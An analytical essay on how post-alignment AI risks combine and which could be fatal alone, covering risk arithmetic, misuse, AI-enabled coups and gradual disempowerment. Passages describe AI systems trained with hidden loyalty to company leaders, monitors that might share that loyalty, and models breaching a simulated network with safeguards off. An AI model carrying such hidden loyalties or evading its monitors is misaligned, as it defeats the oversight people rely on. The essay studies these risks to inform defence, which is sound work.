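The size of the risks also matters. If each were a tenth as large, the chance of avoiding them all would be 92.5% with no overlap and 92.7% with independence. With independence, cutting misuse by one percentage point would then raise that chance by 0.93 points, and cutting moral error by one point would raise it by 0.97, so a multiplicative problem with small risks is very nearly additive. Someone who thinks all the post-alignment risks are small can ignore the difference between the first two rows. But in the third row, misuse happens only where moral error does,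 so reducing misuse alone gains nothing, however small the risks are.

### Turning the product into a sum

In the middle row of the table, the largest risk is the most valuable one to reduce, but this is partly because progress is measured in percentage points. People often take "multiplicative" to mean that the worst problem should be fixed first.

Another measure is the hazard, which is the rate of failure among cases that have not yet failed. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies it to AI systems on long tasks. If a task has many steps, each with the same chance of ending the attempt, the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. If a risk's hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the chance of avoiding that risk is e^(−H). Equivalently, H is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of failure.

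H is 0.05 for misuse, 0.22 for power concentration, 0.11 for gradual disempowerment and 0.51 for moral error. If the risks are independent, these add up to 0.89, and e^(−0.89) is 41%, as before. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a mathematical paper on how long civilisations last, does the same addition for any number of independent threats. The sum holds whether the danger is concentrated in one decade or spread over centuries. If a total of 0.89 were spread evenly over a hundred years, the chance of a good future would halve about every 78 years.

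The risks are additive when measured in hazard, and none has priority. Eliminating misuse lowers the total hazard by about 0.05, as does reducing the chance of moral error from 40% to 37%. Either change raises the chance of avoiding all four risks from 41% to 43%.

Which risk a funder should prioritise then depends on how spending reduces risk. If a million pounds removes the same amount of hazard wherever it goes, the funder can choose any of the four risks. If it lowers the probability of any risk by the same number of percentage points, moral error comes first, because spending on it raises the chance of avoiding every risk by about 1.6 times as much as spending on misuse. If it halves whichever hazard it is spent on, moral error comes first by a wider margin, because halving its hazard adds 12 points to that chance and halving the hazard of misuse adds one.

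### What makes failures come together

Some causes raise several risks at once. A company racing its competitors has reason to drop the classifiers that block questions about bioweapons, put off research on whether its systems can suffer, and hand its own decisions to AI sooner. These choices raise the risks of misuse, moral error and gradual disempowerment, respectively. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six AI risks separately, then describes how they might combine. In its example, a race between states ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

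Weak institutions also link the risks. A state whose courts have lost their independence will struggle both to stop a coup and to make DNA companies obey a screening law. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower version, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down economic and political structures until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger might be an attack that a healthier society would have survived. Shared technology is another link. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, failures may coincide if essential institutions all depend on the same models or infrastructure. One failure can also cause another, as when a dictator with careless values imposes them on everyone.

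A common cause has to be very strong to turn independent risks into a weakest-link problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the world handles AI competently. The chance of misuse is 1% if it does and 9% if it doesn't. The corresponding chances are 5% and 35% for power concentration, 2% and 18% for gradual disempowerment, and 15% and 65% for moral error. Each pair averages to the original figure for that risk. If the failures are independent within each world, the chance of avoiding all four is 78% in the competent world and 17% in the incompetent one, which averages to 48%. Although each risk is four to nine times higher in the incompetent world, 48% is only about a third of the way from the 41% chance if the risks were fully independent to the 60% chance if they overlapped completely.

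The common cause is still worth working on. In this example, making the competent world one percentage point more likely raises the chance of avoiding all four risks by 0.6 points, even though no single risk falls by more than 0.5 points.

Secrecy is harder to classify. If AI companies keep their strongest models in-house, as some of their employees have proposed, outsiders can't see whether a faction inside a company is using those models to gain power, and independent researchers can't test them for signs of feeling. Secrecy therefore raises the risks of both power concentration and moral error. But it may also lower the risk of misuse, because attackers can't rent a model that nobody sells.

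### What makes failures exclude each other

One catastrophe can prevent another. For example, a plague that kills nearly everyone leaves nobody to seize lasting power and no companies to build suffering digital minds. If the first catastrophe always prevented the rest, at most one could happen. That looks like the top row of the table, where the risks are additive.

Cutting one risk by a percentage point can raise the chance of avoiding every risk by less than a point, because a future that escapes one failure still faces those that would have come later. Suppose each of the four figures is the chance that its failure comes first, and misuse, if it happens, always strikes before the others. Out of 100 futures, misuse ruins 5, the other failures ruin 70, and 25 escape. If a future rescued from misuse resembles the other 95, its chance of escaping the remaining failures is 25 in 95. Cutting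 misuse by a point then raises the chance of avoiding every risk by about 0.26 points. If moral error always comes last, cutting it by a point adds the full point, because no other failure can follow.

The top row is correct only when the failures exclude each other because the conditions that produce one protect against another. A world where anyone can run a powerful AI may be prone to attacks but hard for one group to dominate, while a world where three companies control all the powerful models may be the reverse. Preventing an attack in the open world doesn't allow a seizure of power that the attack would have forestalled. Whether risks that rarely coincide are additive therefore depends on why they rarely coincide.

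### Soares and the case that ruin is disjunctive

The best-known argument that many separate things must go right concerns alignment itself. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that most possible outcomes of AGI are ruin and only a few avoid it. He was correcting people who thought he expected ruin only in specific, unusual scenarios. He put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%.

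Soares listed what had to go right under three headings. The world has to allow some safe way of using AGI, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem and solve alignment well enough. And the organisation that reaches AGI first has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, under great pressure and without leaking the technology. Soares left out misuse because he thought that if humanity met all these conditions, the people in charge would probably be reasonable enough to manage the rest. His 90% figure therefore cannot serve as an estimate of post-alignment risk, although the form of his argument still applies.

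Soares agreed that these requirements are not independent. Humanity's chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, he accepted, because a civilisation able to solve one of the problems is more likely to be able to solve the others. He concluded that listing more problems could not push his estimate below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. But he thought that chance was low, citing the American government's response to Covid, which included blocking private testing.

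If nearly everything depends on whether humanity is competent, the length of the list hardly matters, and Soares's pessimism rests on a single judgement about that common cause. Someone more hopeful about competence could accept every item and still estimate a much higher chance of success. Multiplying the items' probabilities is the wrong formula where one item can stand in for another. Soares also granted that this can happen, since a good enough technical solution might make an organisation's internal politics unimportant.

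### The other side's multiplication

Other researchers start from a disaster and multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this for cyberattacks. They break an attack into the steps an attacker has to complete and ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have.

The question of survival as a whole can have a similar structure. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) begins with an argument for doom whose premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four "survival stories", each a way in which one of the premises could be false, and humanity needs only one of them to come true.

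If four independent conditions each have an even chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is about 6%, and so is the chance that none are. The chance of survival is therefore about 6% if survival requires all four, as on a list like Soares's, but about 94% if any one is enough, as with the survival stories.

For risks with separate routes to failure, a complete calculation multiplies probabilities both within each route and across routes, as Murray and colleagues do in their model. Within a route, they multiply the chances that the steps succeed. Across independent alternative routes, they multiply the chances that each route fails, then subtract the result from one to get the chance that at least one attack gets through. Suppose a route to disaster has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole route has a 6% chance. With ten such independent routes, the chance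 that at least one succeeds is 48%. The sceptic can therefore be right that any given route is unlikely to succeed, while the pessimist is right that the overall risk is substantial.

But the routes may share a step. If all ten depend on the same 50% chance that somebody wants to cause mass death, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 48% to 37%. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate each shared step once instead of once per route. They also allow for choices that exclude each other. A thief might smuggle data out over the network or through an insider with a memory stick, but would not try both, because a second attempt raises the risk of discovery.

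Soares's list also leaves out a step between a failed requirement and ruin. One reader objected that he had taken for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. That step needs its own probability.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of ruin from AI, thinks multiplying the probabilities of steps misleads people. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* comes from the 2016 American presidential primaries. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies about a 1.6% chance of winning it. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

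*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main diagnosis, which is that the probability of each later stage has to be conditional on passing the earlier ones. A forecaster estimating the fifth stage has to imagine a world in which Trump has already passed four, where he is clearly a stronger candidate than he seemed at the start. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are reluctant to give probabilities as high as those the market price implied, which were something like 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for surviving the convention after that. Ten steps that are each 99% likely all succeed 90% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step will put the total at 35% at most.

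One nomination is weak evidence that the method fails in general. Multiplying probabilities is valid because the chance that two things both happen is always the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, whether or not they are independent. The errors are using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones are needed and treating optional steps as required.

The same errors can inflate the estimated chance of ruin when someone lists disasters instead of the stages Silver listed. *Universal Doomsday* assumes, before looking at any evidence, that every survival rate from zero to one is equally likely for each threat. The average is one half per threat, so the chance of surviving N threats is one half to the power of N. With four threats, that is 6%. Splitting misuse into biological and cyber misuse makes five threats and lowers the chance to 3%, although nothing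 about the world has changed. A forecaster who gives every new entry on a list at least a few per cent chance of causing ruin also lowers the estimated chance of survival by splitting threats, but by less.

In the example with a competent and an incompetent world, a society that has avoided misuse, power concentration and gradual disempowerment is probably the competent one, so its chance of moral error is 32% rather than 40%. Using the unconditional 40% would understate the chance of avoiding all four risks.

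### How far anyone can estimate the overlap

Even the individual probabilities of these four risks are guesses, and describing their overlap in full takes eleven more numbers: one for each of the six pairs, one for each of the four sets of three, and one for all four together. A statistician could count how often the risks coincide if they had happened many times.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. It reports that most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so the steps of an attack become easier together. But modelling the dependence adds more parameters, and uncertainty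 about those can cancel out the benefit. Murray and colleagues considered copulas, which are formulas that tie events together without changing their separate probabilities, but left them out for simplicity. They also did not model the likelihood that more attackers will try as success becomes easier.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends a better tool, Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link each event to the events that influence it and attach probabilities to the links. These networks can show a single cause, such as racing or institutional weakness, contributing to several failures. Experts can estimate the probabilities where data are missing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats those estimates as degrees of belief, to be revised as evidence arrives.

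Experts' probability estimates are easier to check for some risks than for others. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, in a field with a long record of attacks. The scarcity of recorded biological attacks puts an upper limit on how common they have been, but not on how common they will be once AI can help. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market, so gradual disempowerment seems to fall outside its scope. Estimates of moral error may be even harder to check, because people could disagree about whether it had happened even after the event. Jackson and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can show that a model of catastrophe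 is valid unless the catastrophes it is meant to prevent occur.

The direction of the dependence is easier to judge than its size. Complete pre-emption follows from the definitions of the events, because if everyone has died, no one is left to be ruled. Common causes have effects that can be observed before any catastrophe. Researchers could check, for example, whether companies that cut their misuse safeguards under competitive pressure also cut their oversight of AI decisions and their work on digital minds. If they do, the risks overlap more than they would if they were independent. Such a study could rule out the top row of the table, though it would not establish the chance of all four failures.

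Jackson and colleagues also suggest running several models with different assumptions and checking whether they rank the options in the same order, even if their totals disagree. The three rows of the table pass that test, because in each of them a point off moral error is worth at least as much as a point off any other risk. This ranking leaves out the resources each reduction would take. It also depends on the 40%, which has less evidence behind it than any of the other figures could have. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the philosopher's warning that his own estimates show the right order of magnitude rather than a precise probability. If the chance of moral error were 4% instead of 40%, the chance of avoiding all four risks would lie between 61% and 80%, and the largest risk would be power concentration.

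## Testing whether misuse or power concentration is fatal on its own

The probability calculations are based on the assumption that any one of the four failures would destroy all of the future's value. Four questions help to judge whether a particular failure would.

- Severity: if this failure happened and nothing else went wrong, would it destroy most of the future's value?
- Permanence: would the loss last?
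- Compensation: could success on the other risks make up for it?
- Dependence: would fixing the other risks make this failure much less likely?

A risk is a weakest-link problem if the failure would be severe and permanent and nothing could compensate for it. It is closer to additive if people could recover from the failure or do well enough elsewhere to offset it. Whether a risk depends on other problems affects its priority more than it affects this classification, since even a fatal risk needs little work of its own if progress elsewhere would remove it.

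Severity and permanence can come apart. Suppose humanity has a thousand years ahead of it, and an attack halves the world's output for ten of those years before output returns to normal. This would be one of the worst events in history, but it would cost only 0.5% of the output of the whole thousand years. (That figure leaves out the dead, whom no recovery brings back.)

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

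The best-known argument that misuse could be fatal is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's example of a black ball is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have tried to suppress the discovery, but other physicists would have made it again. Governments could also have banned glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. Sooner or later people would have destroyed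 many cities, whether out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

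Even if very few people would cause mass harm, they become dangerous when many people have the means. Suppose one person in a million would release a plague if they could. If 10,000 people are able to, the chance that any of them wants to is about 1%. If AI makes 10 million people able to, about ten of them will want to. The risk grows even if nobody becomes more malicious. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

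How easy an attack has to be for misuse to be fatal on its own depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead use the year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

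He also describes a world in which powerful states have strong incentives to attack. If a new technology made nuclear submarines easy to track, for example, whichever side struck first might escape retaliation. An AI-assisted first strike would also count as misuse, although most discussion of misuse concerns terrorists and criminals.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it does not make misuse fatal in the sense needed here, because a world that suffered what he calls devastation could still have most of its future ahead of it. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set this threshold below extinction because he wanted to know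 when a disaster would be bad enough to justify much stronger policing and global government.

### Which attacks civilisation could recover from

An attack is unrecoverable if it kills everyone or leaves too few people to rebuild. But an attack that leaves plenty of survivors can also be unrecoverable if the means of attack remain. In Bostrom's story of an easily made bomb, the vulnerability opens when someone discovers the bomb and closes only when people can cheaply protect themselves against it or can no longer make it. If neither happens, survivors who rebuild will face the same weapon as soon as they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

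Most cyberattacks look recoverable on both counts. Attackers could black out a country for weeks and kill many people, but the power stations would still be there, and engineers could fix the flaw that let the attackers in. The main exceptions are attacks that set off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

Biological attacks are more worrying. A pathogen can spread to places the attacker doesn't know about, and the knowledge of how to make it survives the outbreak. A vaccine protects against that pathogen but not the next one. Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, though, because some people live on remote islands or could isolate themselves early. Even a plague that killed nine in ten people would leave hundreds of millions alive. Whether they could rebuild a civilisation as good as the one they lost matters more to the severity of misuse than the number of deaths,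 but it is very uncertain.

If civilisation recovers from an attack, success on the other risks keeps most of its value. A society that had lost a tenth of its people but stayed free and treated its digital minds well could still have a very good future. After an unrecoverable attack, no society would be left to benefit from those successes.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

A vulnerability stays open for as long as attack is easier than defence. Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software is insecure partly because companies earn money from new features but little from fixing bugs. If AI makes programming nearly free, they can do both. Many hospitals and city halls cannot afford staff to install updates and watch their networks, but they could afford AI agents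 that do so day and night. Eventually AI may help programmers prove mathematically that widely used software has no flaws of a given kind.

Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks this early advantage has deep causes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal because a break-in either works or doesn't, while a defender's AI often cannot tell whether it has succeeded. The defender's AI also works on live systems, where a bad update can take down the business it is meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each step and answer for it, which slows defence down.

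Barak and Chismon disagree less than they seem to, because Barak is describing the long run and Chismon the present. Chismon's own agency is building an automated defence system for British infrastructure. If attackers have only a temporary lead, cyberattacks could cause great harm without ruling out a good future, provided that none of them triggers something irreversible before defenders catch up.

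Barak says he is less sure of the balance for biological weapons. Information alone is not enough, because attackers also need materials, equipment and a way to spread the pathogen unnoticed. But he thinks many more people may be able to overcome these physical obstacles for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. He also expects freely downloadable models to improve until developers can no longer keep the information from anyone. Refusals by AI models therefore only delay access to it, and he wants governments to use that time to strengthen other defences, such as DNA screening and fast vaccines.

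One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's arguments is a reason to think the time could be short. They expect AI to speed up research most where people can work by reasoning or simulation, as in computational biology, and less where they need slow experiments, as in drug development. AI could therefore speed up the design of pathogens more than the testing and distribution of vaccines. But an attacker also has to do laboratory work, and some of the best defences, such as masks and clean air, don't require knowing what the pathogen is.

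Barak argues more generally that if people with good intentions control far more computing power than attackers do, they can run more capable AI and anticipate attacks that nobody has tried yet. The argument seems stronger for software than for biology, because defenders can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight but have to vaccinate people one at a time.

### What current models can do

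The strongest recent evidence concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 a model completed one of AISI's attack simulations for the first time, on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

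Three OpenAI models tried to break in without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, and the latest did so faster and at less than half the cost (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
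| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time. We can infer little about other networks from this, because AISI ran every attempt on the same one. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

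The missing security team may be the most important of these limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives GPT-6 Astra a perfect score both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. The newer model scored 52% on avoiding detection, and the older one 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Attack skill therefore seems to have improved much faster than stealth, and a test without defenders measures only attack skill.

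Attacks outside the laboratory fit this picture. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with noisy, easily detected tools, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agency warned that future tools might be quieter. Meanwhile, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month.

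Safeguards on public models are improving but remain incomplete. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusals may matter less than the risk of getting caught. Barak gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer who might happily try a model that can only refuse, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose his whole operation.

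This evidence suggests that serious cyberattacks are more likely, but not that they are harder to recover from. It also doesn't transfer easily to biology, because AISI can let a model carry out an entire attack on an imitation company, but nobody can safely release a pathogen to measure how far it spreads. Researchers therefore have to estimate biological risk by combining separate evidence about each step of an attack, and the last steps determine whether the harm is recoverable.

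### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take power without the human support that dictators have needed until now. It argues that this could happen even in an established democracy.

One risk is that a president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. Each replacement can be legal and look like ordinary modernisation, but if he then gives an unlawful order, nobody in the chain of command can refuse it. Barak describes a civilian version, in which a government sends AI tax inspectors after its political opponents. Human inspectors might resign or leak the plan to a newspaper, but the AI inspectors would not.

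Another route is hidden loyalty, in which the leaders of an AI company train a system to serve them secretly while it behaves normally for everyone else. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup. Their buyers would not know that the robots were aligned with the company's leaders instead of with them. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to each new generation.

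The last route is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and use it to build up their power until they can take over. AISI's results are directly relevant here because the safeguards it switched off restrict public users, while the people who control a model can run it without them. A test with safeguards off therefore exaggerates what an ordinary criminal can do with the public version, but not what a rogue faction inside the developer could do.

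Some developers hope to block all three routes by giving AI a good character, so that it refuses to take part in a coup. Barak thinks this is bound to fail. An AI in a classified setting sees very little of the wider situation and may be unable to tell a coup from a lawful operation. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules and seldom refuse. And he doesn't want AI systems deciding when to leak state secrets, even in a good cause.

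Barak would rather use AI for oversight. An AI monitor can read every document in an archive, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could safely show the monitor more than it would show a human inspector. He worries that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check, and he wants those two institutions, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models too. These measures work well against open loyalty and exclusive access but less well against hidden loyalty, because a monitor from the same developer as the system it watches could share that loyalty.

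### What would make control permanent

A dictatorship with no soldiers or officials left to desert can still end if a foreign power defeats it, or if the ruler dies and his followers fight over the succession. AI could make such a fight less likely, because AI systems that don't age could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions and monitoring his successors.

Foreign rivals are harder to remove. A coup in one country leaves the others free, and they may have AI of their own. Permanent control of the world therefore requires a large lead, but AI could also widen leads. If it compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. Rivals would also have less time to react. In their illustration, if the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

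How much a coup destroys depends on how much of the future it captures and on what the new rulers do with it. Suppose a regime controls a share c of the future's resources and achieves a fraction v of the value it could get from them, while the rest of the world does perfectly. If value simply adds up across resources, the overall result is

1 − c(1 − v)

A regime that holds a fifth of the resources and wastes them all leaves 0.8 of the value. That is terrible for the people who live under it, but other countries can still make up for much of the loss. If a regime controls everything, c is 1 and the result is v. Nobody else has resources to make up for what the ruler wastes, so the outcome depends entirely on how well the ruler uses the resources.

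### Could a good ruler still produce a good future?

If some rulers would avoid moral error, that could partly make up for a failure to keep power spread out.

One reason for hope is that a ruler who controlled an economy run by AI could give everyone alive a comfortable life for a tiny fraction of his wealth. He would have to be actively cruel, not merely selfish, to refuse. Power may also reveal people's aims more than it corrupts them, and some billionaires give away much of their fortune. A ruler who respected many ways of life might go further and let people live as they liked, as long as they didn't harm one another.

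In a podcast interview, MacAskill gave three reasons for pessimism. People who succeed in becoming dictators tend to be manipulative and sadistic. A dictatorship removes the open argument through which societies have improved their morals, because the ruler no longer has to defend his views to anyone. And people who disagree about values can often trade, so each gets much of what they care about most, whereas a dictator who is wrong has nobody to trade with.

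A reader who questioned him doubted the first two. Taking power with AI might require technical foresight more than a will to dominate, so the person who did it might have values no worse than average. The reader did not think highly of average values anyway. Even a free society might lose open argument if AI became so persuasive that the best-funded message always won, and a wise ruler could set up new institutions for moral progress.

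These replies show that a free society could also go badly wrong, but they don't show that a dictator would be safe. Comfort for everyone now alive is only a small part of what humanity could achieve in a vast future. A ruler might feed and house every person on Earth, then spend the other resources of the solar system and beyond on monuments to himself. How much value that future would lose depends on whether one cares mainly about the people alive today or about everything humanity could have achieved.

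The stronger reply is that nobody could correct a ruler's mistakes, however kind he was. Suppose a good future depends on ten moral questions, and a wise ruler has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If every mistake is fatal and permanent, he gets all ten right only 35% of the time. A free society that is no wiser, but notices and reverses four out of five of its mistakes in time, succeeds 82% of the time. If it reverses only one in five, its chance falls to 43%, which is not much better than the ruler's. The case against a benevolent ruler therefore rests heavily on how good free societies are at correcting themselves, and persuasive AI could make them worse at it. (Whether people tend towards good values when they reflect carefully is a separate dispute.)

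A ruler who promises to let others correct him can later break that promise, and so can his successor. If he instead creates courts and parliaments that can overrule him, power is no longer concentrated. A ruler who values pluralism is therefore most likely to produce a good future by giving up his position, so the hopeful case depends on finding someone willing to take control of the world and then give it up.

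### Verdicts on misuse and power concentration

Only a small part of misuse is fatal on its own. In the illustrative figures, catastrophic misuse happens in 5 futures out of 100. If people recover in four of these, losing 5% of the future's value each time, but cannot recover in the fifth, the total loss equals the value of 1.2 futures instead of 5. The unrecoverable attack accounts for more than four fifths of that loss, and preventing it would save twenty times as much value as preventing one of the others. On this view, recoverable misuse is close to additive, while the extreme biological cases are a weakest-link problem. Fixing the other risks would not make those cases much less likely, since one person could still release a pathogen in a free and morally thoughtful society.

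Better evidence about stealth would change the estimate for cyberattacks. Recovery would look much less certain if models broke into hardened networks while skilled defenders tried to stop them, and then disabled the backups and repair systems. For biology, the most useful evidence would come from exercises that measure how quickly a country can detect an unfamiliar outbreak, protect its essential workers and produce a vaccine. Consistently fast results would make even severe attacks look recoverable, while evidence that screening and detection are falling behind the spread of the relevant skills would make recovery look less likely.

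Power concentration comes much closer to being fatal on its own. By definition it involves lasting control that others cannot check, so a coup that people reverse after ten years does not count among the 20 futures out of 100. If control is worldwide, success against pandemics cannot make up for it, and the public's good values have no effect. Only the ruler's values can reduce the loss, and they don't reduce it much. If one ruler in four achieved half of the possible value and the others achieved none, the 20 futures would still lose the equivalent of 17.5. Rulers would have to achieve half of the possible value on average to cut the loss to 10. Control of only one country is less serious, because the rest of the world can still do well.

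Power concentration also depends more on the other risks than misuse does. A large attack could give a government a reason to claim emergency powers and reserve the best AI for itself, which is part of the disaster Barak imagines. A society that still needs people to run its army and ministries is harder to capture. Progress on misuse and gradual disempowerment should therefore reduce the chance of a coup, although some safeguards against misuse could increase it.

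Power concentration could look less dangerous if auditors reliably found hidden loyalties that other researchers had deliberately planted in a model, if armed forces bought AI from competing suppliers and gave courts a way to block its orders, or if rival countries stayed close enough in AI that none could dominate the rest. It would look more dangerous if governments handed weapons and policing to AI systems that answer to one office, or if one developer's private models pulled far ahead of everyone else's and outsiders had no way to inspect them.

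## Testing whether gradual disempowerment or moral error is fatal on its own

The four questions about severity, permanence, compensation and dependence are harder to answer for gradual disempowerment and moral error than for attacks and coups. Attacks and coups happen on particular days, and people know afterwards that something has gone wrong, but gradual disempowerment and moral error could each continue for generations while most people thought life was improving.

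### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people's labour and judgement to function, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

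Coffee is for sale because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and customers can afford it because employers want their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI does the work, most of that income stops going to workers, and their spending has less influence on what companies produce.

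A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Even regimes that committed atrocities needed people to work and fight for them, and eventually collapsed if they could not meet their people's basic needs, a limit that a state that ran on AI would not face.

Companies have several reasons to replace human accountants with AI. AI systems work without rest, and a company can copy a trained system but not a trained accountant. Employers also don't owe AI systems the minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions that they owe their staff. The change can even begin before AI is good enough to do the job. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer of them will study it and firms will train fewer juniors, so human accountants become scarce and firms need AI sooner.

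Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other. Citizens might try to protect jobs through the law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Weaker laws then let them replace more workers.

Under gradual disempowerment, people might grow richer on dividends or state payments while their share of economic decisions fell towards zero. Nearly all economic activity might eventually go into building computers for purposes that no person cares about. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss of potential even if nobody becomes poorer. In a harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

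### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may lose their wages but doubts that everyone would lose control. If people own the AI systems, the profits go to people. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Some people would still be in control, although ownership would be very unequal.

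The essay then asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power. Each could ask a truthful and very capable adviser where current policy was leading. They are few and deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. In online discussions of the paper, another critic added that they would not need to cooperate, because each has a selfish reason to reject any arrangement that would remove them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration.

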